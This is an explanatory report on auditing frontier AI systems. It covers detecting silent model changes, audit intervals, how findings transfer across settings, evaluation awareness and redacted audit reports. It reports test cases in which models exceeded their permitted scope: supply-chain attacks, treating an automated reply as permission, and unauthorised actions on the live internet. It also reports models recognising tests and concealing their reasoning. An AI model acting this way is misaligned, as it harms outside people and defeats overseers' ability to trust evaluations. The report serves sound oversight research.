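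The change in GPT-4's behaviour didn't show that it had lost an ability. The critics explain that a model gains most of its capabilities in an initial training phase that takes months. Developers then repeatedly fine-tune it, which is much cheaper and can bring out or suppress a capability. A model that scores lower on a test of dangerous knowledge after an update may still have the knowledge, and someone may find a prompt that brings it out.

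If auditors have changed their test since the last audit, they can run the old and new tests on both versions of the system to separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of changing the system.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 40% | 45% |
| New test | 55% | 60% |

The two published results alone would show a rise from 40% to 60%, but only five points of that rise come from the change in the system. The other 15 come from the new test. If the new version had scored 75% on the new test, its gain would have been five points on one test and 20 on the other, so the auditors would have to report both gains. Auditors can make these comparisons only if the old version is still available, and in 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months.

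### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints that were both named Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier one completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer one did so in six of ten. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt both times, so a larger token budget doesn't explain the difference.

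Chance might explain the difference. Given nine successes in 20 attempts overall, two equally capable checkpoints would split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37), so these results alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better.

They are also weak evidence that it wasn't. If the true success rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, a comparison with ten attempts per checkpoint would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 12% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting that change, or a few more with Fisher's exact test. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 42 attempts could use 4.2 billion tokens for each checkpoint.

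Other results suggest that the newer checkpoint really was better. It completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the p-value is 0.21 for the second attack alone and about 0.07 for the two attacks together. AISI also records how far each attempt gets, so a comparison could include the progress made in failed attempts.

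The shared name caused confusion outside AISI too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls the two versions "early" and "April" and describes the April version as much stronger. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That was roughly true of the early version, which some of the published benchmark results came from, but Anthropic gave its partners the April version.

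AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. A new checkpoint should therefore prompt at least a short retest, even if the company doesn't announce a new model.

### Detecting a change from outside

Repeating a whole benchmark every day is expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost about $5 a day. Researchers have developed cheaper checks that test for any change in a model's replies without measuring how good the replies are.

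In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the comparison is between a service and a reference copy of the model. The auditor sends both the same prompts and counts the positions at which two replies contain the same token. If both run the same model, a reply from the service should match a reference reply about as well as two reference replies match each other. The test combines the average numbers of matches into a distance:

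distance = matches within the reference + matches within the service − 2 × matches between them

In simulations, the test used ten replies to each of 25 prompts and had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a changed model. The changes included compressing the model to save computing power and adding a hidden watermark to its text. The test then flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) serving Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only one or two would have failed by chance. Some endpoints' output was further from that of Meta's version than a different model's output would have been.

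An auditor who has saved earlier replies from the same service can run the test without reference weights. The test can then show whether a closed model has changed since the last audit, but not whether it was the right model originally.

A cheaper method uses log probabilities, which express the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in return. The researchers compared the average log probabilities over 24 hourly samples with those over the next 24. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

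In 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and their co-authors developed a method for detecting changes to a model that needs only the model's replies. They look for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, the model switches between the two, but a tiny change to the model can make it always choose one. An unchanged model would give three identical replies to one of these prompts by chance a quarter of the time, so the method uses five prompts. It would do so on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

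| Method | What the auditor needs | Result on commercial endpoints | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of about 50 tokens | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights | $146 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | 29 of 189 changed in more than four months | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied tokens | One token | 8 of 53 changed in 23 days | $2.20 |

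The log-probability study found 37 suspected changes at those 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 19% chance of changing between two quarterly audits and a 58% chance between two annual ones. The rate may be much lower at frontier developers. All but three of the changes affected models with public weights, and the researchers saw none at 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years. Seeing no changes in that time is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year.

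The later study's eight changes work out at 2.4 per endpoint per year. This doesn't show that changes have become more frequent, because the researchers chose cheap endpoints and watched them for less than a month. Together AI's public record confirmed one of the eight. For the 2025 study, researchers had asked providers directly, but two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An auditor who ran a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests were independent. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes e-values as a solution. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching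 $20. An auditor who waits for the running e-value to reach 20 can therefore check as often as they like with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### What an alarm can't tell the auditor

An alarm shows that replies have changed, but not why. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors can't tell whether a new model or new hardware caused the change, and they suggest using alarms to prompt a closer investigation. Most alarms would probably be unrelated to safety.

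A check can also miss the changes that matter most. A company could loosen a filter for dangerous biology questions without affecting the model's reply to the letter "x". An auditor should therefore include some requests that the safeguards are supposed to block. A company could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to an unchanged copy of the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors think this could create detectable inconsistencies elsewhere.

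Some resellers offer access to well-known models without the developer's involvement. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three of these services. One service's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model on mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is running the right model, because the test covers only the replies it samples.

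All of these methods work on services that outsiders can query. For a model that runs only inside the company, auditors would need the company's own records of changes or standing access like METR's at Anthropic.

### How the interval relates to the pace of progress

A fixed checkpoint doesn't become more capable with age, but a company's newest model overtakes the last one audited. For findings about a company or the industry, the right interval between audits therefore depends partly on how quickly the best models improve. The table shows how much time horizons grow between audits at three doubling times.

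| Doubling time | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. An auditor who chose a yearly interval in November would have expected time horizons to grow 2.8-fold before the next audit. Under the February estimate, the expected growth was about 5.9-fold. From METR's results on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or four months with Mythos Preview included.

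An auditor can turn a safety margin into an expiry date. If M is the time horizon that would change the verdict, divided by the measured time horizon, then:

time until expiry = doubling time × log₂(M)

METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed for a time horizon of up to 20 hours, about 7.4 times its main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. If time horizons double every four months, that margin would last almost a year. But the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 5 hours 50 minutes, and starting from that figure, the margin would last only about seven months. METR's six-month limit was therefore sensible, while a one-year limit would have depended heavily on the main estimate being right.

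The time until a finding expires runs from the date the auditors gathered the evidence, not the date they published the finding. The newest evidence in METR's four-company report was 64 days old at publication. If time horizons double every four months, they would have grown by about 44% in those 64 days.

These calculations are only a rough guide, and AISI lists several weaknesses in its measurements. It had timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview gives an estimated doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the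 earlier trend doesn't depend on a single result.

Progress also comes in jumps. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's earlier trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A margin expected to last eight months could disappear with one new model. A time horizon measures a model's capability, not the harm it will cause, so doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double the risk.

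### Fixed dates, triggers, expiry dates and continuous checks

| Approach | When auditors look again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | On a date set in advance | They may miss changes between audits |
| Trigger | After a particular kind of change or incident | Someone has to notice it and tell them |
| Expiry date | When the safety margin may have run out | Progress may be faster than they assumed |
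| Continuous checks | All the time | The checks cover only what a cheap test can measure |

Auditing at fixed intervals produces evenly spaced results, which are useful for measuring trends, and a company can't avoid an audit by failing to report a change. But any one interval will be too long for some findings. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review backed by 30 countries, had to publish an update within its first year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year couldn't keep up. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours, a doubling time of less than four and a half months.

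Triggers direct auditors' work to where something has happened, but small changes can add up without setting one off. Suppose auditors retest whenever a model's success rate rises by ten percentage points, and the company makes ten updates that each add three. If the auditors compare each version with the one before it, they'll never retest, even though the total rise is 30 points. Comparing each version with the last audited one would lead them to retest after the fourth update.

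The threshold also has to be larger than the noise. With 42 runs of each version and a success rate near 45%, a rise of at least ten points would appear about one time in six even if nothing had changed. Auditors could check such a rise with more runs before starting a full audit.

A rule that triggers a new audit when the system changes won't work if nobody reports or detects the change. It also won't trigger one if people find better ways to elicit the abilities of an unchanged system. An expiry date covers both cases because the finding lapses regardless. But auditors may then have to repeat an expensive audit of a system that hasn't changed. They could reduce the cost by first checking whether the checkpoint and safeguards are the same and, if they are, spending most of the new audit on recent jailbreaks and elicitation methods.

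Vadlamani and colleagues prefer continuous auditing, in which auditors estimate the risk that a deployed system is breaking a defined limit and keep updating the estimate as evidence comes in. The limit has to be precise enough to measure. They illustrate the problem of an imprecise limit with COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because its false-positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another standard, calibration across groups. Measuring more often wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what to measure. "Safety" is even less well defined, so continuous checks suit narrow properties, such as how often a filter blocks a fixed set of requests.

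The four approaches work better together. For a public API, an auditor could run a cheap check every day and repeat a fixed set of tasks after any alarm or announced change. If the results clearly differed from those of the last audited version, the auditor would run a full audit. The finding would also have an expiry date, in case the cheap checks missed something. Even if monitoring cost a few hundred dollars a year, that would be a tiny fraction of the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a single audit at their lowest level of assurance.

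### Evidence that would settle the choice

Nobody yet knows how often changes at frontier companies undermine an audit finding. The endpoint studies counted changes but did not show whether those changes affected safety, and most of the models they observed had public weights. To measure this, a company could keep a dated log of every change to one product for a year, including changes to prompts, filters and serving. Auditors would repeat the same safety tests every week, with enough runs to detect a change in the results worth acting on.

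They could then test each approach on the same year of data. For a quarterly schedule, they would look only at the results from four weeks. For triggers, they would use the results that followed a reported change or an alarm. They could compare how many important changes each approach missed, how many days it took to find the others, and how many full audits it required.

A year might contain too few dangerous changes for a fair comparison, so the company could also plant some. On secret dates, it could loosen a filter or switch to an older checkpoint in a copy of the product that only auditors could reach. If an approach found eight of ten planted changes, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from about 44% to 97%, so several companies would have to take part to narrow that range.

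The auditors should also repeat their best elicitation on an unchanged checkpoint. If the checkpoint's measured abilities kept rising as people learned to use it better, findings would need expiry dates even at a company that reported every change. If they rose very little over a year, auditors could rely more on triggers and save their longest audits for systems that had changed.

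## Does a finding in one deployment setting hold in another?

Even if a system doesn't change after an audit, the finding may not apply everywhere the developer uses its models. An auditor who tests a model through the API hasn't tested the public app or the agents that write code inside the company.

### What differs between settings

Some examples in this table come from two AISI tests described in AISI's *Incident Report* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

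| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools | AISI's agents could use the internet in a July 2026 test but not in one it published in December |
| Permissions | An agent inside a company may be able to change the company's code, while a public chatbot can't |
| Safeguards | AISI switched off filters that customers can't switch off |
| Users | Teachers plan lessons with the same model that programmers use to write software |
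| Length of task | A chatbot replies in seconds, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the December test took 15.4 hours |
| Model | Staff may use a model that the company hasn't released |

Task length matters because a longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. If each attack has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an agent that encounters ten of them has a 2% chance of obeying at least one, and an agent that encounters 1,000 has an 88% chance.

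Internal use isn't always riskier than customer use. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. It also monitors all of the models' internal tool use, and people on call can stop a run. It then built a similar monitor for customer use. An auditor who had tested the internal monitor would have some evidence about the customer one, but would still need to check how each performs on its own traffic.

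### Internal models can be ahead of public ones

The largest difference between settings may be the model itself. For example, METR's November 2026 assessment covered three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express reports that the first of them, Model 2, finished training in July, so it was still unreleased at least three months later. At the recent pace of progress, the best models can improve substantially in that time.

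Staff impressions also suggest a gap, though the benchmark scores are better evidence. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported about twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With the internal models included, progress no longer looks steady apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

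An audit can be sound and still exclude a stronger model. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but a footnote in its review limited this conclusion to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. That excluded Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners were already using. A reader who applied the conclusion to Anthropic as a whole would have overlooked the model most likely to change it.

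### What AISI found with safeguards off

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of their task. The tests ran in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope clearer.

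Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person might have refused, so the 29.2% rate depends partly on the automated reply in AISI's simulation. The rate could be much lower in a product that waited for a human decision.

In a separate test in July 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks and gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a person caught the most serious attempt.

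| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 122 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also used something another company's agent had left online. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for the overall rate, but the true uncertainty is larger. Another 122 runs without such leftover material might give a very different count.

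AISI's own setup contributed too. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid such actions, because it hadn't thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

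The rates of 29.2% and 10 in 122 don't estimate how often a public product attacks someone. Customers use the models with safeguards on, mostly for ordinary work, and AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. To estimate the public rate, an auditor would need to know how often customers' tasks lead to an attempt and what share of attempts the safeguards stop. If customers gave Astra exactly AISI's tasks, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3% if the safeguards stopped 99% of attacks, and to almost 15% if they stopped half.

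The figures show that the models can act this way without being asked. The public product's safety therefore depends partly on its safeguards, which an auditor should test separately. The results are more relevant to research settings inside AI companies, where agents may have wide permissions and fewer filters. AISI also highlights the risk from agents in internal or privileged-access settings.

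AISI's December test measured capability instead of willingness to go out of scope. It gave the models the goal of taking over part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results support a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, but only in this network. A real company would probably have cloud services and might have security staff, and Zero Energy had neither. The models also started with more internal access than AISI intended. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the success rate in Zero Energy, but they wouldn't show how the models would do against a real company.

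### Two tests that rank the same models differently

Absolute rates depend on the setting, and OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that the ranking of models may too. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
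|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results could be right, because the tests used different tasks and counted different actions, and a model might have learned to respect one kind of boundary better than another. Astra is also more capable, so it may complete attacks that Sol would attempt but fail to complete, in which case AISI's result would reflect skill as well as willingness.

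OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The simulation is better evidence about ordinary coding work at OpenAI than either of the other tests, because its tasks came from that work. It is weaker evidence about rare situations where the incentive to break the rules is unusually strong.

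OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Socket points out that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card described them. Someone who read only the announcement would have seen the 0% but not the evidence against generalising from it.

### When a model recognises the test

Test results may also fail to hold in real use because the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

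Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 2% of tests that it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests and behaves in the rest as it does in real tasks, auditors will see misbehaviour in about 6% of runs. One audit of 100 runs would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12%, which includes the true rate of 10%. Pooling twelve such audits would narrow the interval to about 5% to 7%, which excludes the true rate. Repeating the audit reduces random error but not the bias that every audit shares, so the auditors become more confident in a wrong estimate.

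Using several auditors won't fix this if the model recognises all their tests for similar reasons. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of a company manipulating a test. Software in the cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Measurements on the road exposed the problem, which more laboratories running the same test would have missed.

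The bias could also make models look less safe. A model that knows it is in a simulation might attack more freely because it expects no one to get hurt. AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, so the 29.2% could be too high or too low for the same situation in reality. AISI couldn't yet tell when the agents in the July incident understood that their actions were real.

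Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Because the result came from a single experimental run, it doesn't give the rate for released models. A rise like this can create a false trend. In the example above, it would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 8.4% with no change in how the model behaved in real use. If awareness reached 80%, the measured rate would be 3.6%.

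OpenAI's more recent Astra system card uses a broader measure, "metagaming", which includes any reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model's answer. The measure counts only reasoning that the model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better at controlling what it wrote there. If a model writes about being tested less often, it could therefore be recognising fewer tests, or recognising them without writing so. OpenAI has removed from the card a chart comparing models on an earlier metric, saying that the chart had caused confusion.

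Realistic tests may be hard to build. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that it had put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to reveal little about its surroundings. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. An agent that can learn this much could often work out that it is in a test.

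Auditors can check for the bias by running versions of the same task with more or fewer signs that it is a test. If the model misbehaves more when there are fewer signs, the original result was probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model might still have recognised every version as a test. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, helps because they look less contrived than many tests, although a simulated tool response can still reveal to the model that it is in a replay.

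### Auditing systems in actual use

The most direct way to find out is to examine what systems do for real users, as in the continuous auditing that Vadlamani and colleagues propose. Under their proposal, if the estimated risk that a system is breaking a defined safety, fairness or legal limit gets too high, the developer changes the system and the auditors check the new version.

Vadlamani and colleagues also use a list from NIST, the American standards agency, of six subjects to monitor after deployment: whether the system performs its function, whether the infrastructure works, how people interact with it, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale effects. The list matters for transfer because several of them hardly exist before release. For example, auditors testing a model in a laboratory can't observe how millions of people come to rely on the product.

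In records of actual use, the right answer to a user's question is often unknown, or becomes known only much later. A bad result may come from the model or from someone deliberately misusing it, so auditors have to decide what counts as reasonable use. An overall failure rate can also hide differences between groups of users, such as teachers and programmers.

Statistical methods can also depend on the setting. One fairness method that Vadlamani and colleagues describe sets its thresholds with one group of cases and checks them with another. The standard form requires the two groups to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of cases. If auditors set the thresholds with programmers' requests and applied them to teachers' requests, the method's guarantee would no longer hold.

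The main objection to letting outside auditors read users' conversations is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and business customers send confidential documents. Goyal and colleagues list privacy among the reasons companies resist giving auditors more access. Users haven't necessarily agreed to share their conversations with an outside organisation, even if the company's own systems already scan them.

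Auditors could give the company an automated check to run on its own servers and receive only the counts, so they wouldn't need to take the conversations away or read most of them. Vadlamani and colleagues point to early work on auditing data that stays with several separate holders. The company could also ask users to volunteer, or remove personal details before replaying their tasks. However, volunteers may use the product differently from other users, and removing details can change how a model responds.

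This reply works better for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose a million conversations contain 100 serious failures, and an automated check flags 80 of them along with 1% of the harmless conversations. People would have to read about 10,000 private conversations to confirm those 80. If they also read 10,000 random unflagged conversations, they would have only about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20 failures the check missed. The auditors could improve the check by planting known failures in test accounts, without exposing any real user's data.

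If the company runs the check, the auditors also have to trust that it ran the right version on all the data. A resident evaluator could watch the company run it. Privacy is a much weaker objection for internal use, because the company can tell its staff that auditors will see their work with AI agents, though it may still have trade secrets to protect.

Auditors can sometimes study how AI systems are used without reading conversations. AISI has studied 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what tasks agents perform. Auditors can use such a study to choose which settings to examine, but not to estimate how often agents misbehave there. User reports also reveal problems that no auditor thought to test, but they don't give a reliable failure rate, because most people who see a failure probably won't report it.

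### One checkpoint in several settings at once

Auditors could measure how well findings transfer by testing one checkpoint on the same tasks in several settings during one audit window. A difference between settings then couldn't come from a newer model or a harder test. AISI plans a small version of this. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the next Zero Energy test will start models both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two would show how much the accidental head start helped.

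Features of a deployment setting can interact, so changing one at a time isn't enough. Each figure in this invented example is the share of runs in which a model acts out of scope.

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1% | 2% |
| Chat with tools | 3% | 30% |

In chat with safeguards on, the rate is 1%. Removing the safeguards raises it to 2%, and adding tools instead raises it to 3%. An auditor who tested only those changes would expect 4% with both, but testing all four combinations shows that the true rate is 30%.

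To compare a company's actual settings, auditors would run the same tasks in the public app, through the API and in a copy of the internal environment, first with each setting's normal tools and safeguards, then with the safeguards off. Tasks that might harm someone would need simulated targets, because realism doesn't justify risking a repeat of AISI's July incident. The auditors would also compare the results with a privacy-protected sample of real use from the same weeks. If the model behaved much worse in real use than in tests of similar tasks, evaluation awareness would be one possible reason.

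About 40 independent runs per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misbehaviour from 30% to 6%. The same chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3% would take about 750 runs per setting. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy, that would cost $126,000 per setting. Auditors could save money by first looking for large differences, then spending more on settings where a small difference would change the verdict.

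Comparing the two settings on a single checkpoint could show that findings can fail to transfer, but auditors would need to repeat the comparison on models from several developers to show that findings generally do transfer. If the gap between the API and internal use were similar each time, a later auditor could test one and estimate the other, with a margin for the variation. If the gap varied widely or changed direction, each setting would need its own audit.

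## Can outsiders check the combined conclusion?

To check a conclusion drawn from several audits, a reader needs the evidence behind each one, but developers can usually redact some of it before publication. A reader of a single report can decide whether to trust the auditor, but a series is harder to take on trust because the reader also has to compare the audits. Suppose one auditor attributes 80% of a company's speed-up to AI, and another later attributes 40% of a rival's speed-up to AI. If both companies redacted the reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the companies differ or the auditors counted different things.

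Companies also don't choose what to remove at random. Suppose an auditor has ten measures of how much a company's research has sped up. Five show a speedup of 1.4 times and five show 2.2 times, and the company removes the five that would help competitors most. In the first audit, four of the five it removes are high measures, because they describe the techniques that worked best. By the second audit, rivals know these techniques, so the company mostly removes low measures.

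| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten measures | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Published measures | Four at 1.4, one at 2.2 | One at 1.4, four at 2.2 |
| Average of published measures | 1.56 | 2.04 |

A reader who averaged the published measures would think the speed-up had grown by about 30%, when it hadn't changed. The auditor could prevent this mistake by publishing the average of all ten, but readers would then have to trust the auditor's calculation.

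### What Anthropic removed in November 2026

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on its assessment of research at the company. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not check it. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

| Subject | What METR published | What readers are missing |
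|---|---|---|
| Size of the speed-up | An estimate from benchmark scores, with its interval | Some of the more detailed estimates |
| Cause | That faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible; a best guess that AI accounts for about 80% | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% |
| Possible bottlenecks | That METR saw no convincing evidence of significant ones within 12 months | The analysis of the various bottlenecks |

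In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez gives the 80% figure and notes that the reasoning behind it is missing. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but some were hard to describe clearly without revealing what was redacted. METR warned in an X post, reprinted by ETV Bharat, that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". In the German version of its report, published on uncutnews.ch, METR adds that the redactions make it hard for the public to reconcile this evidence with evidence from other sources, which is what an audit series requires.

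People already disagreed about the cause of the current speed-up. METR thinks it is mostly AI assistance, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got a late, one-time gain from reasoning models. The 80% estimate is METR's answer to that question, but readers can't see most of the argument for it, so they can't tell whether METR considered the rival explanation and had good evidence against it.

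Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

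The second reason is a good one for withholding a technique, but a much weaker one for withholding information about how strongly a piece of evidence supported a conclusion. If METR is right that AI research may be speeding up dangerously, publishing a technique could spread the problem to several more companies. Outsiders don't know how much of the removed material was of each kind. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had commercial reasons to protect both kinds.

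McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is some confirmation, because he presumably knows the evidence, but he isn't independent. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That could help if it contained data METR had to leave out, but if it contained only Anthropic's conclusions, readers would have to take those on trust too.

### The two versions of the August report

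As part of the same assessment, METR had just compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one to check what the public version left out. Anthropic wrote in the public version that the speed-up was not yet twofold, but in the private one its central estimate was just below twofold and it thought a higher figure plausible.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic had set its early-warning threshold there. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor AI development inside the company.

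The public and private statements are consistent, since a central estimate below two is "not yet" two. But they would lead a reader to quite different views of the risk. Suppose the central estimate were 1.9, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 2.6. There would be about a 40% chance that the company had already passed the threshold, and a reader who saw only "not yet" would have no idea that it was so close. (These numbers are invented, apart from the threshold.)

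METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. In its separate review, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't giving its official verdict, wrote after reading the November report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

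This omission is harder to defend than the ones in November, because Anthropic could have written, without revealing any technique, that a factor above two was plausible. The case also shows that an outsider with both versions can catch a misleading summary, although METR's finding came almost three months after the public report.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Goyal and colleagues describe as the only external one, had much tighter limits than METR's work at Anthropic. The three researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

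The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written the report from incomplete records.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Assessment at Anthropic |
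|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Time with the company | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| Company's right to redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Effect of redactions | Some removed; nothing else important to the conclusions, according to the investigators | Most of the best evidence removed |

Outsiders could more easily check the report from the shorter investigation. METR's other work also suggests that the company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it will redact. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing. Those reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, while METR's November team had seen far more. Evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, so a company has more reason to redact their reports. Better access can therefore make a conclusion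 more reliable but harder for outsiders to check.

A company can also influence a report without redacting it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A list of redactions would not show what the investigators softened or never wrote.

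### The dispute over who controls publication

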